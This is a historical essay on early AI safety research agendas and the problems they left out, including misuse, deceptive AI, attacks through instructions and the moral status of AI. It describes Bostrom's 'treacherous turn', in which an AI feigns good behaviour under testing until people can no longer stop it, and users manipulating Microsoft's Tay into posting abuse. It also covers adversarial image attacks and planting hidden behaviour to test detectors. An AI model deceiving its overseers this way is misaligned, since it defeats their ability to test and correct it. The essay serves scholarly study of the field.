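In 2018 a researcher attended a workshop on AI safety and then wrote an essay questioning much of what they had heard there. The essay is valuable here because it was written two years before GPT-3, so the researcher could not have been rationalising a known outcome.

The author criticised what the essay calls mid-term safety work, on problems such as supervising systems that learn from rewards and preventing side effects. These are much the same problems as in *Concrete Problems*. Researchers often defended this work as preparation for far more powerful AI. The author objected that this defence assumes powerful AI will resemble today's AI. If the technology changes in kind, there will be a "paradigmatic gap" between the problems people prepared for and the ones they face.

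The essay draws an analogy to New York in the 1890s, when more than a hundred thousand horses hauled people and freight through the city. They filled the streets with manure, which blew about as dust in dry weather, ran into ground-floor flats when it rained, and fed the flies that spread typhoid. A working horse lasted less than three years on average, and owners often left the carcass in the road. Sweepers cleared paths for pedestrians, factories turned carcasses into glue, and carters took manure to designated blocks. A sensible planner would have seen two options, using fewer horses or removing waste better. Using fewer horses would have stalled the city's growth, so the planner would have looked for ways to remove ever more waste. Then electric trolleys and cars replaced horses, which ended the problem.

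The essay concludes that a problem can become irrelevant, as manure did, or can survive while its solutions become obsolete. Cars run people over, as horses did, but airbags and traffic lights have little in common with the ways people stopped runaway horses. Cars also brought new dangers, such as exhaust fumes. According to the essay, technologists of the horse era could not have foreseen these. Omitting a problem that could not have been foreseen is paradigm-bound in the strict sense.

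The essay's forecast was good in general but patchy in detail. It listed features of machine learning that might not last, including reinforcement learning, the split between training a system and then using it, the idea of separate "tasks", and gradient-based learning (improving a network by many small adjustments to its numbers). Language models did weaken the idea of separate tasks, but developers still train them by gradient-based learning, and reinforcement learning faded and then returned. The essay allowed decades for most of the list to become obsolete, so the forecast hasn't exactly failed. But the warning would have been little help to someone writing an agenda, because a planner who knows that current methods may disappear still doesn't know what problems their replacements will bring.

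The analogy also supports the other side more than its author acknowledged. A planner in 1890 who wrote "vehicles hit pedestrians" would have named a problem we still have. Some problems carry over from one technology to the next, and an author who misses those can't blame the methods of the day.

Xuan (2020) gave a related warning two years later in *AI alignment, philosophical pluralism, and the relevance of non-Western philosophy*, arguing that alignment researchers drew on a narrow set of ideas common in computer science and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The talk named five tendencies, including assuming that knowledge sits in the weights of a neural network rather than in symbols, and that human motivation amounts to maximising a reward. Xuan at first attributed three of the five to the recent successes of deep reinforcement learning.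 When Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, suggested that the cause was deep learning in general, Xuan agreed and changed the text. The correction matters for the agendas because language models also use deep learning. If deep learning narrowed researchers' thinking, the arrival of language models should not have widened it much.

Shah mainly replied that there may be nothing wrong with being influenced in this way, because someone who knows little about how advanced AI will work should pay most attention to the approach that is working best. He granted that researchers follow fashions and that a popular method is therefore less promising than it looks, but he thought that guessing which of a hundred other approaches will come next could easily be worse than following the popular one. He also thought that a million alignment researchers should certainly spread out, that five almost certainly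 shouldn't, and that the field in 2020 was small enough to concentrate. In his view, AI researchers in general could explore the alternatives, and alignment researchers should be ready to switch when one of those alternatives succeeded.

Xuan answered that the history is less reassuring. Expert systems had been the great hope of the 1980s, and another family of methods was in fashion around 2010. In a debate at a large AI conference in 2019, most of the audience voted against continuing to focus on machine learning, although most of the conference's papers were about it.

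If Shah is right, a paradigm-bound omission can be a reasonable result of concentrating on what works, even when somebody could have foreseen the missing problem with enough effort. But his argument requires a field that follows the leading method to notice when another method takes the lead and revise its lists, so it matters how quickly the field did that.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) appeared the year after GPT-3 and describes itself as a revised and expanded collection of problems, made with "five years of hindsight". Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had co-written *Concrete Problems*. It groups its problems under four headings: robustness to unusual events and attackers, monitoring of models, alignment, and "systemic safety", which covers dangers in a system's surroundings, such as weak computer security.

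| Missing or barely present in 2014–2016 | Treatment in the 2021 paper |
|---|---|
| Misuse | A research problem, with work on spotting malicious users and on defending against automated cyberattacks |
| Measurement of dangerous capabilities | A research problem, with a growing set of tests for hazardous abilities |
| Deceptive behaviour as a research task | A research problem, including planting hidden behaviour in a model to check that detectors find it |
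| Attacks through natural-language instructions | A remark that careful prompting may one day produce bomb-making instructions |
| Removable safety training | Nothing direct, though there is a warning that a capability may look removed when it is only hidden |
| Flattery of users | A general concern that models rewarded for human approval may deceive people |
| The moral status of AI | Nothing |

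The best evidence for the paradigm-bound view is the reason Hendrycks and colleagues give for testing capabilities, which is that models can have abilities their makers do not know about. Searching for dangerous abilities makes sense only for such models. An early network that sorted pictures of handwritten digits could do little else, so its limits were clear. GPT-3 learned some arithmetic as it grew, although nobody had set out to teach it any. Users of another model, which linked images and text, discovered after its release that they got much better pictures by adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (video game software) to a request. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the problem of unknown abilities stems from recent progress in machine learning, and their examples support that claim.

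They don't explain the other additions in the same way. They write that they also broadened the scope, which suggests that some of the new problems were already available but fell outside the earlier paper's narrower scope. Misuse looks like one of these, since the criminal with a hacking program already appeared in a footnote in 2016. The absence of moral status also counts against the paradigm-bound view, because the subject was still missing in 2021, after the new methods had arrived. Schulman and Steinhardt were also partly reviewing their own work, and it is more comfortable to say that the technology changed than to admit missing something, even where that is true.

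### A deliberate choice

The omissions may have been deliberate, because an agenda has to persuade busy people to work on its problems, and a long list makes it harder for them to see where to begin. Amodei and colleagues were addressing ML researchers, who had no special knowledge of criminals. On this view, the example of a robot that shuts its eyes to avoid seeing a mess was more useful to those readers than ten pages on criminals would have been, and *Concrete Problems* should be judged by whether people took up the problems it set. It did become influential. Raji and Dobbe chose it because it was so commonly cited, and *What just happened?* treats it as part of a change of direction for the whole field.

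MIRI also selected its problems, but by a different rule. According to Ngo, Soares described its research in 2015 as guided by the question of what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Applying this rule means imagining a world without criminals, careless companies or gullible users, and checking whether a difficulty remains. Most of the seven problems would disappear in that world, so it would be odd to call their omission an oversight.

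Hendrycks and colleagues are open about making such choices. They call their list non-exhaustive, and they set aside policy, privacy, fairness and ethics while strongly supporting work on them. Even under systemic safety, they concentrate on ML experiments because they expect most of their readers to be technical researchers. Their bibliography includes *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report whose many authors include Amodei and Steinhardt. Both had left misuse to a footnote, yet within two years they had helped write a report on it. The footnote therefore looks more like a division of labour than an oversight, though they may have become interested in misuse in the meantime.

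Authors can choose to leave out a problem only if they have thought of it, so the wording of a paper's exclusions matters a great deal. *Concrete Problems* mentions misuse in a footnote, which shows that misuse had been considered. There is no similar sign that removable safety training had been, and it would be far too generous to assume that every gap was a decision.

It is also unclear whether short lists do more good than complete ones. The argument is plausible, but the article by Russell and colleagues was very broad and thousands of people still signed the open letter based on it, although signing a letter takes less effort than doing a research project. Readers also forget the caveats that come with short lists. Raji and Dobbe treat *Concrete Problems* as a taxonomy of AI safety. If careful critics read it that way, a new student deciding what to work on probably will too.

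Finally, whether people can start on a problem depends on the tools they have. In 2016 an ML researcher could test an agent's side effects on a simple grid or in an Atari game, but could not test whether a model lies when it expects to get away with it, because no model could do that. An author who selects problems that people can start on immediately will tend to select ones that suit current methods. Ngo would call that deference to the ML ontology, and in the terms of the 2018 essay it would be attachment to a paradigm. For some omissions, the three explanations may describe the same decision.

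### Where the explanations part

The three explanations do conflict over what people knew, and a dated document can settle some of this. If a 2015 paper clearly describes one of the seven problems, the methods of the time had not hidden that problem from everyone. But only the people who wrote an agenda can tell us, in their own words, whether they had read the paper and moved on or had missed it and should have found it. It also matters where the paper appeared. Ngo believes the missing knowledge was inside the alignment community, among people whom ML researchers dismissed. Raji and Dobbe would look for it in accident investigators' files and psychology journals. In 2016, asking a colleague at MIRI would have been easier than discovering an unfamiliar literature, so an omission of the sort Ngo describes would be harder to excuse.

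They also disagree about scope. Defenders of deliberate omission think "this paper is about accidents" is an honest label that leaves other subjects to other people. Raji and Dobbe think the label itself is harmful. If an accident is a departure from what the designer intended, then a company that knowingly puts an unfinished car on the road is hard to fit into the subject, however clearly the paper defines the term. How much an omission matters depends largely on whether anyone else was working on the problem, because a problem that every agenda leaves to others may get no attention. Misuse had its own report by 2018, and lawyers and ethicists were already writing about privacy.

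The last disagreement is over which problems depend on how developers train their systems. One way to find out is to restate each problem for a 2016 agent that plays Atari games. Misuse is easy to restate, because a criminal can train an agent as well as anybody. Removable safety training has no equivalent, because an agent that can only play *Breakout* has no dangerous knowledge that its makers could train it to withhold. Deception is harder to classify. An Atari agent can't deceive anyone in an interesting way, and an ML researcher in 2016 might fairly have said there was nothing to study. But Soares and Fallenstein had been writing about deceptive machines since 2014, because they were thinking about systems that did not exist yet.

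## What had been said in public by the end of 2016

A document counts against an agenda only if it came out before that agenda, and the four agendas have different dates. Soares and Fallenstein released theirs in late December 2014. The article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark circulated with the open letter in January 2015. *Concrete Problems* followed on 21 June 2016, and MIRI announced its second agenda on 27 July.

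Documents also differed in how much they gave an author to work with. A passing mention only names a problem. An argued warning gives reasons to expect it. A problem ready for experiment comes with a system that people can already test and a way to tell whether a remedy works. Soares and Fallenstein could build on an argued warning, since they were writing about machines that did not exist. Amodei and colleagues wanted experiments to begin at once, so they needed problems that were ready for experiment.

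### Language models before 2017

In September 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google published *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. One network compressed an English sentence into a list of numbers, and a second network used the list to generate a French translation, word by word. Together they did slightly better than a standard translation system built on tables of phrases. Readers at the time had good reason to treat this as a paper about translation.

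Vinyals and Le then applied the method to conversation in *A Neural Conversational Model* (June 2015). They trained one network on film subtitles and another on chats from a computer help desk to produce the next line of a dialogue. The paper includes exchanges about morality and the purpose of life. Human judges preferred the network's answers to those of CleverBot, a popular chatbot, on 97 of 200 questions and preferred CleverBot's on 60. Vinyals and Le also admitted that their network had no consistent personality. Its answer was "lawyer" to one question about its job and "doctor" to the same question worded differently. This was probably the closest thing to a modern assistant in print by the end of 2016, but its replies were short and often vague, and nobody would have relied on it for advice.

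Work on pretraining had also been published. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (November 2015), Andrew Dai and Le pretrained networks for tasks such as deciding whether a film review was favourable, and presented this as a way to get better and more stable classifiers.

*Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (February 2016), by Rafal Jozefowicz and four colleagues, was about scale. Their largest networks had about a billion adjustable numbers and were trained on a standard collection of roughly a billion words. They measured success by perplexity. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the actual word at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* words is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), which is roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step. The best single network reduced the record from 51.3 to 30.0.

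*Concrete Problems* must have been written with knowledge of this work. Three of its authors were at Google Brain, where much of the work was going on, and its acknowledgements thank both Sutskever and Le. These papers contained the ingredients of later problems, but none of them included a warning about those problems or gave readers reason to expect that better word prediction would bring arithmetic, programming or obedience to written requests.

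### Attacks and harms in working systems

The evidence on attacks was much stronger. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it in ways people could not see. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks that had been trained separately. A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published a quick recipe:

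*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, θ the network's adjustable numbers and *J* its error. The formula changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the error. The panda in MIRI's write-up comes from this paper. In February 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used altered images to fool a classifier that ran on an outside company's servers and that they could only query. It misclassified 84 per cent of the altered images.

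Anyone with a trained network could repeat such an attack, so this problem was certainly ready for experiment. But it is quite different from a user persuading a chatbot to break its rules. An attacker can change a pixel's value by a thousandth but can't make such a small change to a word, and an image classifier has no rules that a user could persuade it to break.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay came closer. Microsoft put it on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and within a day users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, in part by telling it to repeat after them. Microsoft took it offline. Two days later Peter Lee, head of the company's research division, wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this attack. Newspapers around the world covered the story three months before *Concrete Problems* appeared. An engineer could still have treated it as one company's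 blunder, because a bot that repeats whatever strangers tell it has an obvious design fault.

On 23 May reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of a commercial program that scored defendants on how likely they were to reoffend. They checked the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent had a medium or high risk score, against 23.5 per cent of the white ones. The vendor replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in either group. By the end of the year researchers had proved that an imperfect predictor cannot generally meet the vendor's standard and also have equal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. Unfair treatment by AI systems was therefore a problem ready for experiment, and Amodei and colleagues named fairness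 among their related subjects. Fairness isn't one of the seven problems, but the ProPublica analysis supports Raji and Dobbe's complaint that systems in ordinary use were already causing harm.

An old finding also bears on whether safety training can be removed. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a neural network can lose what it has learned when someone trains it on new material, and machine learning researchers were measuring the effect again in 2013. They regarded it as a nuisance for people building networks, and it was of no use to attackers until networks had been trained to refuse requests and that training could be erased.

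### Deception, moral status and scale

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014, before all four agendas. In it he warned that an AI could deceive the people testing it, which he called the "treacherous turn". His argument starts with an AI that is still weak and is being tested in confinement. If it is clever enough, it will see that good behaviour gets it released, whatever its real goals are. Its good behaviour is then no evidence about those goals, and it may stop behaving well once people can no longer stop it. Soares and Fallenstein cite the book. Bostrom argued for his warning but did not suggest an experiment, and it is hard to see what experiment he could have suggested with the systems of 2014.

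Bostrom also worried about "mind crime", in which a powerful AI simulates people in such detail that the simulations can suffer. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from the same year, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued that two beings that function in the same way and have the same experience should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The agendas left out moral status even though this argument was already in print.

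Christiano published his case for "prosaic" AI, *Prosaic AI alignment*, on 18 November 2016, after all four agendas, so none of them can be faulted for not considering it. The training method he had in mind was a variant of reinforcement learning. Following his advice would have prepared someone for large neural networks, but not necessarily for ones that learn by predicting text.

| Item | Agendas it preceded | Later problem it bears on | What it gave an author |
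|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images (Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013) | All four | Attacks through instructions | A problem ready for experiment, but only with images |
| *Superintelligence* (July 2014) | All four | Deceptive behaviour, moral status | An argued warning |
| Translation by neural network (September 2014) | All four | None directly | An ingredient |
| Vinyals and Le's conversational model (June 2015) | The two of 2016 | Flattery, attacks through instructions | An ingredient |
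| Dai and Le's pretraining (November 2015) | The two of 2016 | Removable safety training | An ingredient |
| Jozefowicz and colleagues (February 2016) | The two of 2016 | Measurement of dangerous capabilities | An ingredient |
| Tay (March 2016) | The two of 2016 | Attacks through instructions, misuse | A real case, but no experiment |
| *Machine Bias* (May 2016) | The two of 2016 | None of the seven | A problem ready for experiment |
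| *Prosaic AI alignment* (November 2016) | None | Whether existing methods would suffice | An argued warning, too late to count |

Only three of the nine items predate Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. A critic who cites Tay against them is using evidence that appeared fifteen months after they published.

### Critics at the time

Some people objected to the agendas while they were new. On 30 July 2015, Soares defended MIRI's method in *MIRI's Approach*, posted on LessWrong under his username (So8res, 2015). He argued that it is dangerous to create a powerful AI system without understanding why it works. His guiding question was about a simpler world in which researchers had unlimited computing power.

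The commenter jacob_cannell thought this reflected an old style of computer science, which looks for exact solutions. He compared machine learning to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and people judge a new technique by trying it. He also thought unlimited computing power might make the problem harder, because a machine that had it would model the future in ever more detail, and nobody can write down what is valuable in a model that keeps branching. Children avoid this problem, he argued, because their values and their picture of the world grow together. He asked why researchers couldn't test safety early, on a population of a hundred childlike AIs, and keep the safest designs as the population grew more intelligent.

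Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, made the point about computing power more carefully. Sotala agreed with Soares that having more computing power can't make a problem harder, because one can leave it unused, but argued that assuming unlimited computing power may lead researchers to ask the wrong questions. Under that assumption, an AI can keep a single true model of the world, which raises the puzzle of what happens to a goal about carbon atoms when the AI discovers that the true model contains no such things. A real system would switch between many rough models, so the puzzle would take a different form, and Sotala expected ordinary AI researchers to solve that version by experiment.

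Soares replied that he was not looking for exact solutions. He argued that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could also have said that the world is messy and can be handled only with complicated rules of thumb. Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole class of those rules. Soares suspected that AI still lacked tools of this kind. If he could ask a programmer from the future how an AI builds its picture of the world, he expected to hear a clear explanation. He asked whether jacob_cannell instead expected the answer to be "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

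A developer of GPT-3 could have given roughly that answer. Jacob_cannell correctly replied that neural networks were at last replacing hand-built expert systems nearly everywhere. He listed most Go programs among the exceptions, and AlphaGo removed that one within eight months. But he expected successful AI to take the form of artificial brains, and in the exchange he did not raise flattery, misuse or any of the other five missing problems.

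Open Philanthropy had similar doubts about MIRI's research, and stated strong reservations when it made MIRI a grant in 2016. The staff member who led its work on technical AI safety explained them in 2017. He gave MIRI's theory of reliable reasoning, once mature, about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if little other safety research took place, and about 10 per cent after allowing for other research. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone fix or design a working system. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. The funder had also asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and they had not been enthusiastic.

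That preference anticipated RLHF fairly well. But the detailed reasons date from 2017, so the record for 2016 should include only that there were strong reservations. Like the commenters on LessWrong, he was recommending a method, not listing what might go wrong with it.

### Warnings and forecasts that have not come true

An author in 2016 was also hearing confident predictions that turned out badly.

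- In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Thirteen years later nothing on that scale has happened.
- In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels carrying paying passengers by 2021. It did not. Other companies now run driverless taxis in some cities, so the general idea was early rather than wrong.
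- In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described at book length a society of copied human brains running on computers, which he expected within about a century. Nobody is close to making one.
- In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals still train them.
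- In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform where agents could learn to use games and websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse. It hoped for a single agent that would master unfamiliar tasks quickly, and soon abandoned the project. Companies later built agents that use computers in this way, but on top of language models.

AI safety researchers also misjudged some things. One defender of MIRI later conceded that, before deep learning took off, its staff had wrongly thought more computing power was unlikely to be enough without deep new insights into intelligence. The rapid takeover Bostrom feared, in which one AI project gets far ahead of the rest of the world in days or weeks, has not happened so far.

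These examples are a selection, and a different one could make the period look wiser or more foolish. But they do show that prominence was a poor guide to which predictions deserved attention. Hinton knew more about neural networks than almost anyone, and his forecast about radiologists was more specific than anything in *Superintelligence*. An agenda that gave a page to every prediction from a respected source would have had no room for side effects or reward hacking. Altered images and biased risk scores stand out because people could check them in 2016 without relying on a forecast.

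### What the old texts claimed

Even when a document is from the right year, readers may disagree about what its author meant. The longest such argument in AI safety is about Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far away from it, and the wish-granting machine throws her out. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, would probably understand such a request. Some people concluded from this that MIRI had been wrong about how hard alignment is. MIRI's researchers answered that they had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to care.

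Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought that this exchange skipped a step between understanding human values and caring about them, namely specifying them. Specifying them means producing a function that people can consult, which takes an outcome and returns its value about as reliably as an ordinary person would. Understanding alone doesn't provide such a function, because an AI might understand our values and still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett accepted that MIRI never thought understanding would be the obstacle. But he believed that MIRI had presented specifying and caring as two separate difficulties, and that GPT-4 came close to removing the difficulty of specifying, because anybody can ask it whether an outcome is good and get a sensible answer.

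In the replies, both sides found support in the same papers. Barnett quoted a paper on value learning in which Soares wrote that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Soares answered with the paper's abstract, where he had written that even a machine that understood its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Barnett also quoted what he called MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which is the published version of Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 report. In one paragraph, Soares and Fallenstein explain that understanding is not enough, since people know what evolution "intended" sex for and use contraception anyway. In the next, they call it implausible, if not impossible, to write out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form, and then propose that machines learn those intentions from examples.

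Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. Barnett said he had not claimed otherwise. Another reader pointed out that the dispute was about AI systems before superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's answer had no bearing on it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, then suggested testing what Yudkowsky used to believe by asking how he would have reacted in 2008 to being told that computers would master language years before they surpassed us. Bensinger was sure that Yudkowsky would not have said a major part of the problem was solved.

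Part of the argument was about whether a function like Barnett's is useful. One reply compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random number and asking whoever picks up, which also takes very little code but which nobody thinks solves alignment. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes it. Soares proposed an experiment in which a model trained only on text from before 1990 is asked what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted that it would come up with the indirect schemes that safety researchers later invented for finding out what people value.

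Barnett relied on two sources that, in the form he quotes, date from 2017, so nobody writing an agenda in 2016 could have read them. One is a talk in which Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room after being told to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. The other is a web page on which someone, apparently Yudkowsky, wrote that a function that read our true values off a physical description of the universe would probably solve "the whole problem". Both are still decent evidence of what MIRI thought a few months earlier.

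The evidence from before 2017 supports Barnett's claim that MIRI presented specifying human values as a serious difficulty. This result is weaker than it sounds, because MIRI itself proposed that machines learn values from data, and Barnett says the complexity of values shows little more than the need for this. Neither side produced an early text stating plainly what a merely human-level AI could tell us about right and wrong.

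The dispute did bring out an expectation about timing. A footnote in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes a reader who wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Yudkowsky answered "Well said" in 2010. In context he seems to have meant that control would soon follow understanding, not that understanding language was most of the problem. The footnote also quotes Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky did not predict language abilities like GPT-3's so early. If MIRI's researchers thought that fluent machines would arrive shortly before overwhelmingly powerful ones, they had little reason to plan for years of chatbots that flatter people and fall for tricks. This would explain some gaps in their agendas without assuming that they misunderstood human values, though the evidence for it is one old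 comment and one later admission.

### What people remember having thought

A researcher who worked on alignment at OpenAI in the late 2010s later wrote in a forum answer that by 2017 he expected RLHF to work pretty well with language models. He says this expectation affected his choice of research and his discussions inside OpenAI but was not clear in his public writing.

He may well be right. OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for learning a reward from human comparisons in June 2017, although they tested it on Atari games and simulated robots, not on text. He also links to his archive and asks readers to judge for themselves, admits that his reading of his own record is probably biased, and lists mistakes, all of which tend to make a witness more credible. He had expected reinforcement learning over long tasks to matter more than it had by the time he wrote, and he had overestimated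 the need to break problems into small pieces for separate copies of a model. Hindsight bias tends to make people remember their predictions as more accurate than they were, so a memory of having been wrong deserves more trust than a memory of having been right.

If accurate, the recollection shows that one well-placed person could imagine RLHF on language models soon after the agendas came out. That is some evidence against the view that the methods of the time kept everyone from seeing the possibility. But it does not show that people writing the agendas should have known. By the researcher's own account, the expectation was not public, and it dates from 2017, too late to have informed any of the four documents.

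Other claims in the same answer are easier to use because he gave dates and referred to public texts. He says he pointed out in 2016 that inputs designed to fool a system would probably be the first sign of serious trouble, and that alignment researchers should therefore adopt the outlook of computer security. He also refers to a 2015 post about agents built on language models. Anyone can look these up and see how prominent each idea was, whether he argued for it, and what else he predicted that month.

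Public papers are also imperfect evidence of what people thought, because some authors may have seen more than they published. Another alignment researcher warned against reading too much into papers written for machine learning conferences, where authors could not always give their real reasons. He had heard second-hand of a reviewer who found a paper technically sound but wanted it rejected because its motivation was the safety of general AI, which the reviewer did not believe in.

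## When a stated scope excuses an omission

All four agendas include a sentence or two about their limits. These sentences were written at the time, so they are better evidence of what the writers set aside on purpose than anyone's memory is, but some excuse an omission better than others. Some writers named a problem and left it to other people, and some excluded a problem and gave a reason. Others wrote only that their list was incomplete, and many problems are not mentioned at all.

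### Problems named and left to others

At the start of *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues write that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", and then limit the paper to accidents. Near the end they list six related problems, each with one question and some references.

| Problem | Question, in brief | Works cited |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | How can developers protect privacy when they use sensitive data, such as medical records? | 2 |
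| Fairness | How can they make sure that systems don't discriminate? | 6 |
| Security | What can an attacker do to a machine learning system? | 6 |
| Abuse | How can anyone stop people from using such systems to attack or harm others? | 1 |
| Transparency | How can people understand what a complicated system is doing? | 4 |
| Policy | How can society predict and respond to the economic and social consequences? | 4 |

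They add that research on these topics has "both urgency and great promise". Nobody can fairly accuse them of being unaware of misuse.

Naming an exclusion proves only that the writers knew about the problem, not that accidents deserved more attention. Leaving a problem to others makes sense only if others are working on it. The references show that they were for fairness and security, but the only reference for abuse is an open letter about autonomous weapons. More than 20,000 people had signed it, but that doesn't show that any of them were researching the problem. The list was meant to be brief, so a single reference doesn't prove that nobody was working on abuse, but it suggests that the writers had no established group of researchers in mind.

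Transparency is the opposite case. Chris Olah, one of the paper's two lead authors, wrote or co-wrote two of the four works cited. This excuse is about as strong as one based on scope can be, because he was leaving the problem to a field in which he was already active.

A heading can also cover more than its writers had in mind. Amodei and colleagues exclude security, which they define as defence against attacks on a legitimate system, such as a criminal's attempt to fool a face recognition program. Talking a chatbot out of its rules fits that definition, but it would be too generous to treat it as a declared exclusion. The works they cite under security include studies of altered inputs and of tampered training data, and a reader in 2016 would not have guessed that the heading also covered persuading a machine in plain English.

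MIRI also named exclusions. In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares set aside machines that copy a human brain in software, though he strongly endorsed other people's work on their risks. He also said that getting the world to coordinate when everyone has short-term incentives to cut corners was an important task, but not MIRI's. He explained that MIRI had only three researchers, chosen for their mathematics and computer science rather than their political acumen. That is a good reason for MIRI not to do the work itself, but a weaker one for leaving the work off an agenda, since an agenda also lists problems for other people.

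### Reasons that can be checked

MIRI's first agenda contains the clearest example of an exclusion with a stated reason. Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that researchers could start on immediately, that few people were studying, that mattered for safety in particular rather than for AI in general, and that nobody could safely leave to a future AI. They called program verification (proving mathematically that software does what it should) "absolutely crucial" for very reliable programs, but left it out mainly because an active community was already studying it.

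That reason was true when Soares and Fallenstein gave it. Russell and colleagues, writing at about the same time, cite a complete operating-system kernel that researchers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. Soares and Fallenstein named the problem and gave a reason that anyone can still check, and no other exclusion in the four agendas is as well supported.

Crowding doesn't explain why the seven problems are missing, however. Hardly anyone in 2014 was running experiments on deceptive machines or testing for dangerous capabilities, so Soares and Fallenstein could not have called those fields crowded. They left such problems out because they required problems that researchers could start on at once, which Soares later spelled out as room for productive mathematical research.

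Soares explained the idea with a computer the size of Jupiter whose task is to make as much diamond as possible. He argued that even with that much computing power, nobody would know how to write the program, because it would have to find the carbon atoms inside its own model of the world. He counted language, by contrast, among the problems that people could already solve in principle. Given a tamper-proof box that supplied conversations, asked questions about them and scored the answers, a big enough computer could try every possible program up to some size as an explanation of the box, keep those that fitted the scores so far, and use them to choose its answers. He thought problems that were already solvable in principle mattered for making AI more capable but had lower priority for making it safe.

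The argument is sound within its limits, but it concerns a machine that nobody will ever build. Whether a Jupiter-sized computer could learn to answer questions has no bearing on what happens when a company offers millions of people a machine that answers them fairly well. When Soares set aside the theoretical problem of language, he also set aside the practical systems that led to several of the seven missing problems. He mentions in a footnote that other people favoured reducing the task of building an aligned AI to that of reliably predicting human behaviour. Language models learn by predicting what people write, so they are closer to that approach than to the diamond machine.

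Amodei and colleagues also explained that they avoided superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents and could make it needlessly speculative. That was probably right for an audience of working machine learning researchers, but it excluded the setting in which people had thought hardest about deceptive machines.

### Disclaimers and silence

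A general disclaimer that a list is incomplete doesn't excuse a particular omission, because it doesn't name what was left out and would excuse any other omission equally well. Russell and colleagues write that their examples "should by no means be construed as an exhaustive list", and Taylor and colleagues write that their list of eight "is not exhaustive". This is true of almost any list of research problems, and it isn't evidence of whether the writers considered misuse and rejected it or never thought of it.

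The references that accompany a disclaimer about scope can matter more than the disclaimer itself. Taylor and colleagues refer readers to MIRI's earlier agenda, *Concrete Problems* and the article by Russell and colleagues. *Concrete Problems* refers them to MIRI's work and the same article. A reader looking for research on chatbots that flatter their users would have followed these references back to the same few documents without finding it.

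FLI's companion survey, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, did better. It acknowledges that some important questions "are missing", invites potential grantees to suggest topics its compilers hadn't thought of, and promises updated versions. This doesn't excuse any particular gap, but it gives people who notice one a way to fill it, and possibly funding.

An unexplained omission is harder to interpret than any of these. *Concrete Problems* contains nothing on the moral status of AI. Its authors may never have thought about the subject, thought it belonged to philosophers, or feared it would put readers off. We can't tell which from the paper. Any excuse for an unexplained omission has to come from outside the document, such as evidence that nobody had yet stated the problem. That excuse fails for moral status, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already argued the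 case in print.

### Systems that only give output

One stated reason deserves a full test because it concerns the kind of system that later became dominant. Amodei and colleagues write that systems that only output a recommendation to people, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm" compared with machines that control industrial processes.

The sentence is the closest the paper comes to explaining why it says much more about robots than about machines that talk. It isn't strictly an exclusion, because it supports the paper's argument that growing autonomy makes accidents more serious, and the paper later proposes an experiment with speech recognition.

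"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites nothing to support its claim that systems that only make recommendations to people typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm. The reasoning is probably that a person can ignore a recommendation. If a phone mishears a name and offers to call the wrong friend, its owner can see the mistake and cancel the call. Chatbots at the time were also too poor to persuade anyone of much.

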